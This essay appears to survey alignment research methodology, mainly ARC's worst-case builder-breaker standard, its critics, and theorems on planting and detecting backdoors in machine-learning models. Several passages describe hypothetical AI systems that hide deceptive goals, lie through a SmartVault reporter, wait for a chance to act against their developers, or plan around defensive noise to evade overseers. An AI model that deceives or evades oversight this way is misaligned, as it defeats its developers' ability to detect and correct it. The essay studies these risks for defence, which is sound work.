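His second reason is that extreme cases are simple. A commenter on Shlegeris's post called the worst case the second-simplest assumption, after the assumption that the problem never comes up. Mathematicians often prove results about the worst case long before they can prove anything about the average one. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, replied that this depends on the field. In machine learning, one can assume the worst about many different features of a situation, so "the worst case" isn't a single simple problem. He had once written a paper that made a few statistical assumptions and assumed the worst about everything else. This was much harder than working with the data he had, and the method was too brittle to use because the few statistical assumptions weren't realistic.

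Both can be right, because they have different jobs in mind. The breaker chooses the world, so she can pick one that's easy to think about. The builder needs a method that works in every world the breaker might choose, and handling a long list of simple worlds may be harder than handling one complicated world.

The third reason is that a solution to a hard version of a problem should also solve the easier versions. Shlegeris illustrates this with public-key encryption, whose inventors asked how two strangers could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. Shlegeris argues that this assumption is useful even though usually nobody is listening. Either the cryptographer finds a method that also works in every milder situation, or she learns that people will have to keep eavesdroppers out some other way.

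Alignment researchers make similar assumptions. They look for competitive methods as if governments and companies won't cooperate at all, though they don't believe this. When they develop relaxed adversarial training, which is meant to train an AI out of bad behavior without needing the exact inputs that would trigger it, they assume they have no tools for looking inside the network. They expect to have some but want an alternative to relying on them. Christiano hopes that a method designed against a very wide range of failures will work even though he doesn't know what future AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive.

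The analogy is strongest where one situation is plainly a milder version of another. An eavesdropper who reads every message can do anything that one who reads half of them can, so protection against the first also works against the second. Many of the worlds in alignment research can't be ranked this way. An AI that reasons with a tidy Bayes net is different from one that reasons with a sprawling, messy network, not a more dangerous version of it, so a method that copes with the tidy AI could fail with the messy one. Only a method that works in every world on the list has a guarantee. If *R(p, w) ≥ t* for every *w* in *W*, and the actual world *w\** is in *W*, then *R(p, w\*) ≥ t*. If the researcher has wrongly excluded the actual world by assumption, she loses the guarantee.

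If a method succeeds in the hard case, we can infer that it would succeed in the easy one, but a failure somewhere doesn't show that people should leave the method unused. Suppose the passing score is 50. Method A scores 90 in the actual world and 0 in a world that we can't rule out, while method B scores 55 in both. Only B meets the worst-case standard, but A would serve us much better in the actual world. If B didn't exist, A might be the best method available, even though it failed the standard.

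Christiano also draws on the history of cryptography to defend his loose way of working. He says early cryptography could be described as telling stories about how someone might learn something about your secret. These stories gradually turned into exact definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents. He admits that most of theoretical computer science gets through this stage quickly. Until alignment researchers get through it too, they can't be as exact as cryptographers about which dangers a solution would cover.

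His last reason is that if there is no solution, he would expect to find some "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. People could then look at a clear hard case and ask what would have to be different for an AI to be safe. He compares the problem to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nobody has answered it, but mathematicians have learned a good deal about why certain kinds of argument can't settle it. This benefit isn't guaranteed either, because a researcher could reject many methods for unrelated reasons without finding a hard case that explains them all.

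### A bet on long odds

Christiano estimates a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survives worst-case evaluation, which he says is high enough that he is very excited to gamble on it. This fits his estimate of about 50% that no big theoretical insight is coming, since a strategy found through theory would presumably need one.

This is ordinary reasoning about probabilities and payoffs. The same person rejects a training method because it fails in one unlikely world but accepts a research program that he thinks is at least as likely to fail as to succeed. These choices are consistent because he doesn't require the program to succeed in every world. Maximin, which compares only worst outcomes, would give him no reason to prefer his program to an experimental one, since either could end after years of work with no method and no explanation. He prefers his own because he thinks the chance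 of success is decent, the reward would be large, and failure would probably still teach us something.

Christiano says his estimate of the odds of success comes mostly from "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and that it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. Some of his optimism comes from his own history. The project had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and he had since come to believe that AI assistants could extend human judgment and that the theoretical ideas looked practical for real machine learning. He is also encouraged that people surprisingly often either solve theoretical problems or come to understand why they can't. He also notes that modern machine learning itself rests on simple algorithms that looked good on paper and then worked at scale, so perhaps alignment can too.

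The track record is the weakest of these. Mathematicians and computer scientists usually work on precisely stated problems, and Christiano admits that his problem statement is "incredibly imprecise". He suspects that it has a precise problem underneath and that precision isn't what makes theoretical problems solvable. But these are further intuitions, and he lists feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method.

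Christiano's general outlook depends little on this research succeeding, as an exchange in the comments shows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, objected to an earlier version of the post that called egregious misalignment a strange failure. He thought any simple scheme would produce it, and said nobody could yet describe code that would avoid it. Christiano answered that he was far more hopeful about new alignment techniques, but that this lowered his estimate of the total risk by perhaps 25–50%. More of their disagreement came from his view that people were much likelier than Yudkowsky thought to get by with "winging it" until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. Such improvised methods would mostly fail the worst-case standard, so Christiano rejects them as answers to his research problem, but he thinks they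 have a real chance of getting us through the next stage.

### Which bad worlds deserve the effort?

Shlegeris offers another reason for thinking about bad worlds, and this one uses probabilities from the start. Suppose the chance that things go well depends on the gap between how much progress researchers have made, *a*, and how hard the problem is, *d*. He suggests the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

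*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))*

When the problem is far harder than the progress made, *p* is close to 0, and when it's far easier, *p* is close to 1. The slope of the curve, *p(1 − p)*, measures how much a small amount of extra progress raises *p*. The slope is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01 or *p* = 0.99. The same small amount of progress therefore raises *p* about 25 times as much when success and disaster are equally likely as when either one is almost certain.

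Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should then focus on worlds that are worse than she expects, because those are closer to even odds. Shlegeris believes that many prominent alignment researchers focus on surprisingly bad scenarios for basically this reason. Someone who thinks disaster is 99% likely should instead focus on worlds that are better than she expects. Shlegeris finds this reasoning in a dialogue by Yudkowsky, in which a security expert won't spend time on small improvements to a careless project because she thinks it will almost certainly fail anyway. So the calculation supports work on moderately bad worlds, and it gives the very worst world as little weight as the very safest one.

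The slope is also only part of the sum. The benefit of working on a world *w* is roughly

*P(w) × p(1 − p) × Δa*,

where *P(w)* is the chance that *w* is the actual world and *Δa* is the progress that a given amount of effort buys there. Shlegeris's comparison is decisive only if the other two quantities are about equal. A coin-toss world with a 1% chance of being actual comes to 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, and a fairly safe world with *p* = 0.9 and a 50% chance of being actual comes to 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, which is 18 times as much.

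Steinhardt liked the illustration but denied that it singles out the 50% worlds. He thought the problem might well be more tractable in worlds where the risk is only 10%. The slope there is 0.09, so if the same effort buys three times as much progress, the product is 0.27, which is more than the 0.25 for the 50% worlds. He also pointed out that the choice depends on what everyone else is doing. If they all work on the 50% worlds, an extra researcher should probably work on the 90% ones.

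Steinhardt's third point weakens the case for choosing a world. Many ideas are useful in more than one world, and so are the people a project recruits, the skills they learn and the organizations they build. That favors problems that seem tractable and relevant in almost any world, provided few others are working on them. He didn't think this outweighed everything else, but thought it probably explained some of the difference between his approach and Shlegeris's.

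Their biggest practical disagreement was about the worst case. Steinhardt expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, and he was more hopeful that assumptions based on experiments would hold up far into the future. Even so, he thought a project could be worth doing when he didn't expect it to reach its goal. He was excited about a Redwood project that tried to make language models reliable against inputs designed to fool them, though he expected full reliability to be out of reach with the techniques of the time. He had once attempted a competition on a similar problem with images and failed completely, but he still thought he had spent his time well.

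### Working on an idea without accepting it

Philosophers of science call that attitude pursuit. In 1977 Larry Laudan distinguished two contexts in which scientists judge theories: acceptance, where they choose which of several competing theories to treat as if it were true, and pursuit, where they choose which ones to work on. *Scientific Promise* (2026), a paper on the distinction, explains that accepting a theory brings a strong commitment to believe it and its predictions, while pursuing a theory need not. Pursuit is justified by the insight that the work might bring, so a theory can be well worth pursuing without being acceptable.

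*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) rejects the view that pursuing a theory is accepting it by a lower standard, because scientists would then always pursue the best-established theory. Laudan had asked how it could ever be rational to use a new theory, since it is bound to be less well tested than its older rivals. The answer has to be that scientists judge it by what they might gain from developing it. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) calls this quality "promise" and notes that the grounds for pursuit and for acceptance often differ.

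Researchers have far more practical experience with training on human ratings than with imitative generalization. If they pursued whatever was closest to being acceptable, nearly all of them would work on human ratings. Christiano worked on imitative generalization because it might handle a difficulty that human ratings can't. He kept looking for repairs after finding a story in which it fails, and he didn't have to believe it would work to do so. The worst-case standard can guide the choice of what to work on well even if many of the methods it rejects would be fine in practice, because rejecting a method as a solution is weak evidence of how much researchers would learn by studying it.

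Laudan's distinction between acceptance and pursuit implies that a researcher may work on a method she doesn't accept, but it doesn't settle whether to release an AI system trained with that method. Acceptance concerns what scientists treat as true, and releasing a system is an action. A company might release a system under close monitoring without accepting that its training method is safe. It might also hold back a system it believes is safe, because the consequences of being wrong are too serious.

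Pursuit can also become an excuse, because if a project needs only promise, researchers can claim that almost any project has some. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* finds accounts of how scientists should assess promise worryingly open-ended. Christiano does better than most here, since he says what he hopes to find, how likely he thinks he is to find it, and what he would still expect to learn if he doesn't.

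### Does the search end up in a strange corner?

In a comment on Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Alex Turner argues that the builder-breaker game can lead researchers badly astray. He thinks it encourages them to condition on one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may have lost touch with the real problem.

Turner gives the example of a network that has learned by predicting and imitating data, and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond but not for approaching other objects. A breaker will point out that the reward fits an agent that wants diamonds and an agent that wants whatever produces reward equally well. Many people then conclude that basic reinforcement learning (training by reward) obviously won't work, and start designing something complicated. Turner conjectures that the network begins with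 a usable concept of a diamond and no detailed model of its own training. If the first rewards attach to the diamond concept, he expects that concept to shape everything the agent learns later, so the agent never develops a desire for reward. He admits that he may be wrong, but he wants researchers to ask which training conditions would make him right or wrong. He thinks that assuming the danger rules out the most promising solutions before anyone has examined them.

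Suppose a researcher has heard five independent objections and thinks each has a 20% chance of being correct. If she treats all five as facts, she is planning for a situation with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The worst-case standard requires a method that works whether or not each danger is real, so it doesn't require her to assume that they all are. But it does rule out simple reinforcement learning as a full solution, so she could end up in the corner Turner describes even without treating the objections as facts.

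Demski replied that Turner might have overlooked the builder's right to answer. A builder can make the same argument about diamonds that Turner had made. The game is supposed to guide a search, and a researcher who gets stuck should go back to ideas that had looked unpromising. If people treat every counterexample as decisive and never go back, Demski suggested, the fault may lie in how they play. He added that when the breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can respond by testing it.

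Turner largely accepted this. He said he hadn't separated the ideal game from the game as people usually played it, and that he was criticizing his own imperfect memory of how people played it. He agreed with Demski's guess that Turner's point was mostly about using experiments to reduce uncertainty. He had already sketched one such experiment, in which researchers could take a network trained by imitation, use interpretability tools to find the concepts that drive its decisions, and watch which of those concepts grow stronger under further training by reward.

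The reply works better for Demski's version of the game than for Christiano's strict one. Demski lets the builder argue that a danger is improbable, and he then weighs the probability. Under Christiano's standard, improbability alone doesn't help the builder, who has to show that the story is implausible or state an assumption that excludes it. In Turner's example, the assumption would be that the first rewards attach to the diamond concept. A researcher who states that assumption, instead of dropping basic reinforcement learning after the failure, can treat it as a method with one known condition and use Turner's experiment to check that condition.

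Turner and Demski still disagreed about what such an experiment would prove. Demski was reluctant to generalize from present networks to highly capable future ones, which he compared to guessing the landscape beyond the next hill by studying this side of it. He argued that a large enough network may by chance contain the beginnings of both an agent that wants diamonds and an agent that models its own training, so something in the training has to favor the first. Turner expected the early steps of training to favor simpler concepts. He also objected that Demski's argument would count against any training signal, even a perfect one. One commenter replied that this might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard by default.

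They did find a specific question whose answer could change Demski's mind. He would regard the problem of hidden, deceptive goals as basically solved if researchers had a measure of simplicity, and good reason to believe that training which favors simple networks by that measure would filter out the ones that model their own training. The measure would also have to be compatible with everything else people want from an AI. He knew of several attempts to make such an argument and thought none had succeeded, but he didn't think the direction was obviously wrong.

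## When no proposal can pass

A researcher who keeps rejecting methods and looking for better ones is betting that some method works in every plausible world. Christiano concedes in *My research methodology* that finding one "may just be an impossible task". When he describes the task, many people think it is clearly impossible, because any algorithm will surely go badly wrong under some conditions. Steinhardt likewise expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible.

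If these critics are right, the standard loses much of its value even as a research heuristic. A researcher can use a test on paper to narrow 100 ideas to ten, but if the test rejects all 100, it doesn't help her choose which to pursue.

### Learning without assumptions

Steinhardt bases his pessimism on the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert published the best-known of them in 1996. They show that no program that learns from examples does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen, when performance is averaged over every way those cases could turn out.

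Suppose there are four closed boxes, each either full or empty, and a program has looked inside the first two. The other two could both be full, both be empty, or be one of each in either order. If the program makes definite guesses about them, it gets both right in one of these four situations, one right in two of them, and none right in the worst, for an average of one out of two. A program that flips a coin for each box has the same average, but it can expect to get one right in every situation, and no program can guarantee a higher expected score.

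The SmartVault's reporter is in the same position on questions that people can't answer. A data-consistent world includes an account of how trained networks behave on new questions. If every such account is allowed, the labels are compatible with a reporter that answers all of these questions honestly, one that lies on all of them, and any mixture of the two. Better labelers and more cameras would leave fewer such questions, but they wouldn't guarantee anything about the rest.

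One can object that networks don't generalize in arbitrary ways, because training favors some patterns over others. But Christiano wanted a method that doesn't depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalize. The critic can therefore argue that no proposal can pass if Christiano allows every way a network might generalize. If he uses evidence to exclude some of them, the critic can reply that his method is only as reliable as that evidence, and that he might as well have started with experiments, as Steinhardt prefers.

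The dilemma is serious, but it treats all assumptions as equally risky. It's fairly safe to assume that a network won't learn to tell the truth on Tuesdays and lie on Wednesdays when nothing in its training mentions the day. It's much riskier to assume that the network will answer questions using a human concept of a diamond. A method that needs only the first assumption would be an advance on one that needs the second, even though neither would work in every conceivable world.

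The critics can also point to experience with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Dan H, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum after Redwood's adversarial training project fell short, called the result "wholly unsurprising" after almost a decade of similar failures by hundreds or even thousands of researchers. He cited RobustBench, a benchmark of defenses for image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best classifier known at the time got fewer than half the pictures right when attackers could make barely perceptible changes to them. This is a mild worst case compared with the ones alignment researchers consider, because the attacker can make only a slight change to one picture and everyone agrees on the right answer.

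That record is good evidence that worst-case reliability is hard to achieve with known methods, but weaker evidence that it is impossible, since people can still recognize the pictures after such changes.

### The best worst case can be bad everywhere

Another participant in Steinhardt's discussion drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same theorems. If all learners do equally badly in their worst case, then every learner achieves the best possible worst-case performance, and so does a brute-force search that tries every possibility. On this reading, the worst-case problem is trivial, and researchers who want to make progress have to look at average performance.

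The two don't disagree about the mathematics. Steinhardt is asking for an acceptable result in every world, while the other commenter is asking for the option whose lowest result is highest. The difference matters whenever nothing is acceptable everywhere. Suppose the passing score is 70, and a researcher is comparing two methods in four worlds:

| Method | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Lowest | Average |
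|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 95 | 95 | 20 | 20 | 76.25 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Anyone who optimizes for the worst case picks Q, because its worst result is 60 and P's is 20. But Q falls short of 70, the minimum acceptable result, in all four worlds. P is acceptable in three of them, and if the worlds are equally likely, its average also meets the minimum.

Christiano's standard rejects both methods. That is better than recommending Q, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which method is closer to a solution. The average doesn't settle that question either, because it depends on how probable each world is. If World 4 has probability *q*, P averages 95 − 75*q*, which is below 70 when *q* is more than a third.

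A researcher can learn more from where each method fails than from either summary number. P has one known failure, in World 4. She can try to fix it, or work out what would have to be true for World 4 to be impossible. Q needs improvement in every world, and ruling out any one of them wouldn't help it. Even if no method will ever pass without further assumptions, she can still compare methods by how much she has to assume for each to pass.

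### Comparing a method with what was possible

One commenter replied to Steinhardt that even in machine learning, a lot depends on how people define the goal. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but it is reasonable to aim for low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best available option would have done in the same world.

Suppose a program has to predict rain or no rain every day for 10,000 days, and each morning it hears from ten forecasters. An opponent chooses the weather to be as awkward as possible. If the opponent tosses a fair coin every day, no program can expect to be right on more than 5,000 days. So nobody can promise an accuracy of, say, 80%. But consider a different measure:

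regret = (the program's mistakes) − (the mistakes of the single best forecaster).

A simple procedure keeps this small. The program gives all ten forecasters equal weight at the start, and each day it follows one of them at random, with chances in proportion to the weights. After each day it cuts the weight of every forecaster who was wrong by about 4%. With *N* forecasters and *T* days, and a cut chosen to suit those numbers, its expected regret is at most

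√((*T*/2) ln *N*).

For ten forecasters and 10,000 days, that comes to about 107 mistakes, or roughly 1% of the days. Over a million days, it's about 1,073, or 0.1%. The bound holds for any sequence of weather, as long as the opponent must fix each day's weather without seeing the program's random choice for that day.

The opponent can make every forecaster useless, but then none of them does better than the program. To make the program look bad by comparison, the opponent has to let at least one forecaster do well, and the program then gives that forecaster more weight.

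Christiano's requirement that a method be competitive is already a relative standard. *My research methodology* requires a competitive AI only to do nearly as well as an unaligned "benchmark" in the same world. If nothing useful can be learned in some world, the benchmark does badly there too, so the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out meeting this requirement. His other requirement isn't relative, but a machine that does nothing meets it in every world. Each requirement can therefore be met on its own, but whether one method can meet both is an open question.

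The commenter who brought up regret hoped that "having your robot not deliberately murder you" would turn out to be a similarly sensible goal in the worst case, but added that nobody yet knew whether it was feasible. In the comments on his own post, Christiano defended a similar hope by contrasting AI with bridges. If someone asked him whether it should be possible to design a bridge that stays up even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be to ask why that would be possible. But if code he had written was searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would feel that something had gone extremely wrong in a way he could have prevented.

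The person he was talking to didn't find this helpful, because someone who pulls the pin on a grenade and sits on it has also suffered a preventable failure, as has an amateur lion tamer who gets his head bitten off. The same person did see one difference between the cases. Any bridge will break under a heavy enough load, whereas there is at least some possible way to handle lions and AI well besides leaving them alone.

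Christiano claims less than his critics sometimes suppose. He says few failures are so clearly different from what people want that we can hope to avoid them even in the worst case, and that even those failures are not necessarily easy to avoid. His intuition that they can be avoided is a reason to look for a method, but weak evidence that he will find one.

### What mathematicians have ruled out

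A proof would make the critics' case much stronger. Some of the closest theorems concern backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave on certain inputs while it behaves normally on nearly all others. An AI that cooperates until it sees a good opportunity to stop would look much like a backdoored model to its developers.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for judging loan applications. The firm could hide a mechanism in the program that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and then sell this service to applicants. The researchers ask whether the bank could detect the mechanism.

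They prove two results about inspectors with a realistic amount of computing time. In the first, the inspector can only feed the model inputs and look at the outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, the firm can add a backdoor to any model so that the inspector can't find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. In the second, the inspector sees the whole model and all its training data, and still can't tell whether it has a backdoor. Here the firm follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. This stronger result covers two fairly simple kinds of model and assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

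These theorems rule out a general inspection that would certify any finished model from an untrusted supplier. They also make it harder to certify that a model is immune to adversarial examples. Even if there were a perfect way to train immune models, a supplier who could plant an undetectable backdoor in them could deliver one with an adversarial example for every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from an immune model.

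The theorems do not cover what the bank could achieve by supervising the training. It could supply the random numbers itself, or demand a proof that the firm had followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and they say this approach suits a bank that is buying only computing power. A bank that also relies on the firm's expertise is in a much harder position. An AI company that trains its own models is closer to the easier case because it controls the random numbers, but it may still not understand what its training produces.

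Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the inspector an easier job. She no longer has to judge the whole model, only whether the particular input in front of her would set off a backdoor. They define success through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function *f* and a distribution *D* of inputs.
2. Chance draws an input *x\** from *D* to be the trigger.
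3. The attacker builds an altered function *f\** that differs from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs but does differ at *x\**.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f\** with the trigger, at even odds, and has to say which.

The random draw in step 2 matters because attackers who picked the trigger themselves could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is the larger of 1/2 and

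1 − *c* × *d* × *ε*,

where *c* stays within fixed limits and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Suppose *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. Then *d* × *ε* is 0.001, so the defender loses roughly one game in a thousand, give or take the constant. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch, because an altered function that is nearly identical to the original has to be rather strange at the trigger.

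Real defenders have limited time, so whether they can succeed depends on the class of functions. If an efficient program can learn the functions in a class from examples, an efficient defender can protect that class. But for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss. This result rests on two cryptographic assumptions: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that people can scramble a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behavior it started as.

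The circuit theorem rules out a single efficient detector that works on every program of reasonable size, but it leaves open detectors for narrower classes of programs and defenders who have more information. Christiano and colleagues point out that anyone with the secret key used to make their unbeatable backdoor could easily detect it. AI developers have access to the whole training process and all the data, which might also be enough to detect a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network is scrambled in some looser sense.

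The encouraging half of their results may not carry over to AI either. The trigger in the game is random, but a deceptive AI need not misbehave at random. Some of the defenses also work by learning a fresh copy of the function, and if ordinary learning produced a deceptive AI the first time, it may do so again.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training data can't hide a backdoor behind a cryptographic barrier. If training installs a secret rule from labeled examples, training has learned the rule. A defender who has the model, knows the training procedure and holds as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. Kaneko tested this on four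 language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attack and recovery both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret rule was computationally hard to learn.

Kaneko leaves open what happens when an attacker writes directly into the model's weights or tampers with its random numbers. He also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger. For a deceptive AI, this assumes away most of the problem, because developers don't have labeled examples of the situations in which their AI would turn on them.

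According to a worst-case bound in the same paper, for any learner and any class of VC dimension *d*, there is some rule that takes on the order of *d*/*ε* examples to learn with an error rate of *ε*. The bound describes the hardest rule in the class. Because *d* is enormous for a large language model, recovering every possible backdoor can be impossible, but the one a defender actually faces may still be easy to recover. If an attacker installed it with 500 examples, a defender with 500 of her own can recover it.

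All three papers assume an intelligent opponent, but the training process isn't one. Their theorems describe what happens if the set of worlds includes everything such an opponent could build. They give Steinhardt good reason to expect trouble from very wide sets of worlds, but they don't show that Christiano's set is too wide.

### Narrowing the worlds

The simplest way to make an impossible demand achievable is to exclude some of the worlds it covers. Christiano and colleagues couldn't defend all circuits, but they could defend decision trees, which are programs that work through a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Their defense works as long as the trees are reasonably small and every input is equally likely. The defender only counts the questions on the path to the tree's answer. A normal small tree rarely goes through a very long series of questions, so a long series is a warning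 sign. The check takes about as long as running the tree once.

Someone then has to show that the real system belongs to the smaller class, and a modern neural network has little in common with a small decision tree. The researchers ask about an intermediate class, circuits of reasonable size in which no path from input to output is very long. Under a standard assumption, no efficient program can learn these circuits from examples, but it is an open question whether an efficient defender could protect them.

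They also give a way to promise less in advance and check more later. One of their defenses compares the suspicious function's output with what similar functions would produce on the same input. It's reliable only if the similar functions are usually accurate. Even when nobody can prove this for a whole class, the defender can test whether it holds for the function she has received. For alignment, the equivalent would be a method that sometimes fails but lets its developers reliably detect when its conditions aren't met. In those cases, they would know that they didn't have a usable method.

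### Assuming the worst about everything but one thing

Another repair makes one strong assumption and leaves everything else unrestricted. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) wanted to estimate how often a model makes mistakes on new, unlabeled data. Without assumptions this is impossible, because the right answers could be anything. They assumed that the input splits into three parts that are independent of each other once the right answer is fixed, and that each part contributes separately to the model's total error. They assumed nothing about how the model was made, and the new data could be very different from its training data.

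A simplified case shows how this can work. Three programs look at different evidence and say whether a diamond is in a room. Each is right with the same probability *p*, whatever the truth is, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If each pair agrees 82% of the time, the accuracy *p* could be 0.9, since 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, but *p* = 0.1 fits equally well. An observer can narrow *p* to these two values without checking the room, but cannot tell which is correct. Steinhardt and Liang's general method has the same ambiguity. If a model learned to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, and the meanings of the two were then swapped, unlabeled data could not reveal the swap. Their method therefore reports the most favorable interpretation.

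The method is only as reliable as its independence assumption, the one assumption it does not treat pessimistically. Suppose the three programs are SmartVault reporters that learned from the same people's labels. When a thief leaves a convincing fake, all three may report that the diamond is safe, and the formula treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Steinhardt later called the paper's method too brittle to use.

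### Settling for low regret

A regret bound, like the one for the weather program, holds in every possible world, but it compares a method only with the available alternatives. If the best of the ten forecasters is wrong on 4,000 days, the program can be wrong on 4,107 and still satisfy the bound. Similarly, an AI might do nearly as well as the best model its developers could have trained, but that doesn't make it safe if all those models would betray them.

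The weather program also learns by making mistakes, so people must be able to survive each one. The online notes *low vs high stakes alignment* discuss Christiano's argument that training an AI continually while it works would keep its regret low, under certain mathematical conditions. They then describe a difficult case for this kind of reasoning, in which a catastrophe has 100 preconditions and meeting any one of them does no harm. Adding up the harm at each step gives zero until the last precondition is met, and by then it is too late to correct the AI. The notes suggest counting each precondition as a harm. That could work, but only if people can recognize the preconditions beforehand.

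One can weaken the demand further by averaging regret over possible worlds, weighted by how probable each seemed at the outset. According to a reply under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, any reasonable algorithm for learning from rewards must have an average regret that eventually vanishes, for some natural choice of those weights. The reply adds that today's deep-learning versions meet such bounds too, but that researchers don't yet know the right weights or how fast the regret shrinks. Both gaps matter for safety, because an average regret of 1 allows a regret of 1,000 in a world with a weight of one in a thousand, and a guarantee that regret eventually vanishes doesn't cover the period before then.

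### Requiring success in most cases

Engineers who run large websites promise something like a response within a fifth of a second for 99% of requests, and rarely for all of them. Theorists of machine learning often use a similar standard, called "probably approximately correct" learning. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, find a rule that is wrong on at most a share *ε* of cases. It must do so whatever the true rule in a given class and whatever the distribution of examples. The standard therefore applies to every world of a certain kind but allows a few failures in each.

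That is usually a good tradeoff for ordinary errors, but it may be a terrible one for egregious misalignment, because the failures needn't be spread at random. In the backdoor game, the altered function agrees with the normal one on all but a share *ε* of inputs, so it satisfies such a guarantee while containing the backdoor. An AI waiting for a good opportunity to act against its developers could also satisfy it. If the AI behaves well on 99.99% of a million requests, it behaves badly on the other 100, and it may have some choice about which ones.

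One could instead require a method to succeed in a stated share of worlds. Method P is acceptable in three worlds out of four, but calling that 75% assumes that each world deserves equal weight. Any such percentage depends on how the worlds are weighted, so this requirement needs probabilities, which the worst-case standard does not.

### Nudging the hard case

The last repair is to check whether the hard case stays hard after a slight change. This check became famous through the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig devised in 1947 for problems such as finding the most profitable mix of products for a factory with limited labor and materials. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and one of the best plans is always at a corner. The algorithm starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighboring corner is better.

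In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly squashed cube on which Dantzig's version of the simplex algorithm visits every corner. A cube in *n* dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so with 50 variables the algorithm takes about 10¹⁵ steps, which would take a computer running a million steps a second more than 35 years. By a strict worst-case standard, people should have dropped the algorithm, but companies had used it successfully for decades because the number of steps it needed on real problems was typically only a small multiple of the number of constraints.

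Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference in 2001 with an approach they called smoothed analysis. An opponent still chooses the hardest problem, but then small random errors creep into its numbers. If *T(x)* is the number of steps the algorithm takes on problem *x*, *g* is random noise and *σ* is the size of the noise, they measured

the maximum over all *x* of the average of *T(x + σg)*.

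This measure equals the ordinary worst case when there is no noise, and it approaches an average over random problems as the noise grows, because the opponent's choice matters less. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex algorithm, the measure grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/*σ*. So the bad cases for that version are rare, and a little imprecision in the data is enough to remove them.

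Adam Kalai and Teng later applied the idea to learning. As far as Christiano and colleagues know, nobody has established whether an efficient program can learn small decision trees from examples in which every input is equally likely. Kalai and Teng showed that an efficient program can learn them under most distributions in which each part of the input varies independently. The equal-probability case could be an exception, but a small random change to the probabilities would almost certainly avoid it.

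This argument works only if something disturbs the hard case after the opponent has chosen it. Factory data contain measurement errors that nobody arranged, but an AI looking for a way around its overseers might observe the disturbance first and plan for it. Goldwasser and colleagues found the same weakness in a defense that adds random noise to a model's inputs to neutralize a backdoor. The defense works if the defender knows a limit on how far a doctored input can differ from the original. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can build a backdoor that survives it, and the defender might then need so much noise that the model becomes useless on honest inputs.

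Even so, smoothed analysis suggests that it is useful to ask whether the failure in a counterexample survives small changes to the story. It does in Christiano's story about an AI that simulates every atom, and in the one about a SmartVault reporter that imitates its labelers. A failure that depends on an exact coincidence, like the path through Klee and Minty's cube, is a much weaker reason to abandon a method.

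## Judging whether the method has produced useful results

ARC has judged alignment proposals by their worst case since 2021, and it still has no proposal that passes. The standard could still be a good research heuristic, because a heuristic only has to improve people's choice of what to work on. Outsiders can check the counterexamples, which is one sign that it does. It would be better evidence if trained networks failed in the ways the counterexamples describe, or if people found uses for ideas that fall short of the full standard. Ideally we would also compare ARC's results with what the same researchers would have learned from experiments in those years, but we can't know what that would have been.

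### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways of training an honest reporter. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prize-winning proposals dealt with every counterexample ARC had listed so far, but did not necessarily solve the problem. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post encouraging people to enter, the contest was mostly meant to find researchers ARC might hire.

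ARC grouped about 90% of the entries into families and published a counterexample to each. These are the main ones:

| Proposal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
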